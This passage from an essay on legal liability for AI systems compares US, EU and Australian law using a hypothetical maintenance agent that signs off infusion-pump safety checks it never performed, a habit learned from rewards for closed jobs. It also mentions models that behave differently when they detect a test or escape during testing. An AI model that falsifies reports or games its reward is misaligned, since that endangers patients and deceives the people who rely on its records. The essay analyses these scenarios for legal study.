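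A malfunction is good evidence of carelessness only if careful developers usually avoid it. Suppose 100 agents are on sale, 80 from careful developers and 20 from careless ones. If 5% of the careful developers' agents (4) and 60% of the careless developers' agents (12) falsify checks, three-quarters of the agents that falsify checks come from careless developers. But if falsification is hard to prevent and 30% of the careful developers' agents (24) do it too, two-thirds come from careful developers.

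Ramakrishnan considers the inference of negligence strong in his main examples, which are models that encourage suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions. The inference is weaker for false sign-offs unless the patient can also show that the company rewarded closed jobs, and she would need the company's records to prove that.

### A single notion of defect in Europe

European law does not require the patient to choose a category. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for.

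According to the directive's preamble, "entitled to expect" refers to the safety that the public at large has a right to, not what a particular person expects. A court could therefore hold the agent to a high standard even if most patients had never heard of it or had grown used to bad software. The preamble adds that expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining medical devices. For products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, the court must also consider any failure to serve that purpose. An agent that manages safety checks arguably belongs in that group, although the company might describe it as office software.

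Under another provision, once somebody has proved that one product is defective, a court may treat others in the same production series as defective without testing each one. This could matter a great deal for the agent, since its copies share the same weights. The preamble does not mention AI models, but it would be hard to argue that identical copies belong to different series. A patient in Lyon might then rely on proof about a copy in Madrid, provided the hospitals' instructions did not explain the difference in behaviour.

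A court that drops the categories can still rely on some of the comparisons behind them. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the 1985 directive's test to people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. He avoided the terms "manufacturing" and "design", but still called the infected bags "non-standard" because they differed from the ones the producer meant to supply. If a court judged the pump agent by what its maker actually sold, the flawed agent would be the standard product. The court would then have to decide directly how safe such an agent should be, and the company would try to reintroduce the cost of a safer one as one of "all the circumstances".

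The European Union directive settles several questions that remain open in the United States. Software is a product whether it runs on a hospital's computers or the company's servers, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Information is not a product under the directive, so the company could again argue that a false entry is only text. But according to the preamble, software can cause damage through its execution.

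The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The pump agent acquired its habit before release and its weights did not change afterwards, so this provision is not aimed directly at it. The reasoning still helps the patient, since it would be odd to excuse unexpected behaviour just because it developed before release, when the company had a chance to test for it.

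If the company later introduced the habit through an update, it could not escape liability by proving that the original agent was sound. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the usual defence for defects that arise after sale is unavailable when the defects come from software within the manufacturer's control. The patient also has less need to prove an alternative design. She does not have to identify a better product, though the presence of one on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

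### Presumptions, and defects that nobody could discover

The patient must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Several presumptions in the European Union directive make this easier, although the company can rebut each one.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | The pump agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to produce | The product was defective | It withholds its tests on late jobs |
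| The product broke a mandatory safety rule | The product was defective | It lacks logs that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective | It signs off a check with no reading |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage | A fault the skipped check would have caught led to the overdose |
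| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | She cannot explain how the weights produced the entry |

The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, so Escola would have had little trouble. It also mentions machine learning when discussing technical complexity. A court can accept that proof is too difficult without the claimant explaining an AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. She must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Before then, if her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose.

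A company can still escape liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Its control lasts for as long as it can supply updates. If the agent was released in January and another hospital reported false entries in March, the company would struggle to use this defence against a patient injured in June.

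The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have predicted it. For example, emergent misalignment was hard to predict before 2025, but a developer could have found a model's toxic answers by asking it ordinary questions. The pump company could have found the false sign-offs by simulating late technicians. It would have a stronger defence if the habit had a very rare trigger or disappeared whenever the agent detected a test.

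Even then, the reasoning in the English blood case might defeat the defence. For part of the period in question, no test could identify the infected bags. The judge nevertheless rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew models learn to exploit their rewards could not rely on its inability to find the problem in a particular model. Courts in the European Union do not have to follow that decision, but the directive lets member states remove the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

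### National laws in Europe and Australia

A patient generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive until her country passes a law implementing it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted one, while ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. Member states are not supposed to make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, but Jones Day found notable differences among the drafts.

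*Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) notes that the two regimes will run side by side for a time, because products already on the market stay under the old rules. Like the new rules, the old ones have a single notion of defect, but they leave more doubt about whether software is a product. If an update with new weights substantially changed the risks of an agent sold before the deadline, the law would treat the agent as a new product from that date, which could bring it under the new rules.

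Britain is no longer bound by EU directives. According to Legal 500, its Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on whether software and AI systems should count as products, and a final report is expected in late 2027.

Under Australian law, which largely follows the 1985 directive, goods have a "safety defect" if they are less safe than the public is generally entitled to expect. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that the statute has defined software as goods since 2010, and that an injured person can sue without having bought the software. The pump patient would therefore start in a stronger position than in most American states. Nguyen still wants a new test for defects in AI and clearer rules on which of the companies that develop and deploy a system count as its manufacturer.

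### Proposals for stricter liability

Weil would go further than the European rules. He argues that courts should treat developing and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. People who blast rock must pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. Under such a rule, the patient would need to show only that the agent caused her overdose, not that it had a defect.

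Ramakrishnan sees two doctrinal obstacles. Under the current Restatement, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and advanced AI is spreading quickly. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but it might limit the rule to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Signing maintenance records would not qualify, so the patient's claim would again depend on the kind of defect.

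The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, has written a model bill for American states called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill is less radical than its strictest provisions suggest. Its July 2026 text classifies frontier AI models as products, even when developers supply them as services. It also bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or "contrary to its design". So the pump company could not defend itself by showing that its specification forbade false sign-offs.

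But the bill leaves the definition of a defect to each state's existing law, including the rules on manufacturing defects, design defects and warnings, so the patient would still face the problem of classifying the defect. The bill also adds factors for the court to consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model and whether the developer had reasonable safety protocols and did reasonable testing. The factors on protocols and testing concern the developer's conduct, which brings the inquiry closer to negligence.

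These rules would still help her. Under the bill, a control does not rule out a defect if nobody could use it in practice, so the company could not rely on an approval button that a technician would have to press thousands of times a day. Developers would have to keep records of tests and incidents for at least six years, and a court could draw an adverse inference against a developer that failed to produce them.

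The bill might not cover the pump agent. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and the definition excludes models designed and deployed only for one well-defined task in a constrained environment. The company would argue that this exclusion covers its agent. The patient would answer that managing a maintenance queue is more than one task, or that the agent runs on a general-purpose model.

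### Benefits that the developer does not receive

The main economic objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, while other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose the agent earns the company $10 million a year and causes $20 million of injuries, but prevents another $30 million by finding faults sooner than an overworked maintenance department would. Its net benefit is $20 million a year. The patients it protects pay the company nothing, so if the company had to pay for every injury, it would lose $10 million a year and withdraw the agent. Under negligence, the company could keep selling the agent as long as it took reasonable precautions.

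Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not correct decisions about particular model behaviours. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about drug doses would make its model refuse too many legitimate questions, however large the subsidy. A subsidy precise enough to prevent this would be very hard to administer.

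Ramakrishnan accepts that this objection applies less to liability for clear malfunctions. Useful medical advice may sometimes lead to harm, but discouraging it would deprive people of its benefits. A false sign-off benefits nobody, except perhaps a company or hospital that wants the job closed. The remaining risk is that the company would stop its agent from handling any late jobs, including those it would have handled correctly.

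### Harm larger than the developer's assets

Strict liability can also give a developer too little reason to take care when an accident could bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it would have a reason to take extra precautions, because they might persuade a jury that it was not at fault.

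The effect can be calculated from his second example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes that each reduce the risk of a $200 billion disaster.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected liability, capped at $5 billion | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
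| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is much better for everyone else. If a jury would excuse a developer that had adopted the advanced programme, that programme would cost only $50 million in total, and the developer would prefer it to the basic one.

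Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. On his figures, though, that programme would cost $200 million even with full protection from liability, while the basic programme costs $60 million including expected liability. Negligence therefore improves the incentive in this example, but not enough for a complete switch unless the developer also fears for its reputation.

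Weil proposes punitive damages to address this problem. If a model caused a modest injury in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the court would add damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for dangerous behaviour while it still had money. None of this affects the pump patient much, because a company that causes $20 million of injuries a year can probably pay or insure against them.

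### Models that companies use but never sell

American product liability law also excludes products that are not commercially sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model for its own use as an online sales agent. The model endorses a customer's delusions about his brother, and the customer attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim against the developer, but he can sue for negligence. A malfunction rule in negligence would therefore cover cases that section 3 of the Restatement does not.

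The pump company could create the same gap by running the agent itself and selling hospitals a maintenance service instead of the agent. Even if the weights, the false entry and the overdose were all the same, an American court might find that the company had supplied only a service.

The European Union directive is broader here because it covers products that a company makes for its own use and first uses commercially in the Union. A maintenance firm running its own agent in a French hospital could therefore be liable. The directive would be less help to a business attacked by a model that escaped during testing in California. The model might not have been first used in the Union, only natural persons can claim, and property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded.

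Incidents during testing have revived interest in a separate European law on AI liability. The European Commission withdrew an earlier proposal in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for legislation and concern about harm before commercial deployment. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

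### What other developers learn from a specific finding

A rule that does not require the patient to identify the flaw may also leave everyone else without an explanation of it. If a court found that a programmer had connected the reward to the wrong field, other developers would know to check their code. If it found that the company had deliberately rewarded closed jobs, they would know to reconsider their own rewards. If it found only that the agent was less safe than the public had a right to expect, they would not know which to do.

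Lawsuits can produce such information because claimants have to look for it. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, partly because the risk-utility test leads claimants to hire engineers to examine the design. If claimants could win by proving only a malfunction, they would have less reason to pay for that work.

He does not think this justifies making an injured person prove more than she should have to. It is arguably unfair to impose extra cost and uncertainty on someone with a good claim so that others can learn from her case. He also expects many claimants to investigate anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The *Raine* complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

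That incentive is weaker for the pump patient if the company made an ordinary mistake and punitive damages are unlikely. She would probably accept a settlement that covered her losses, even if it kept the training records secret. European courts can order disclosure, but they can also protect trade secrets. A company that refuses to produce its records faces a presumption that its product was defective, and the patient may be content to win on that presumption. Other developers would still not know that a reward for closed jobs had produced the false sign-offs, and some may be using the same reward.
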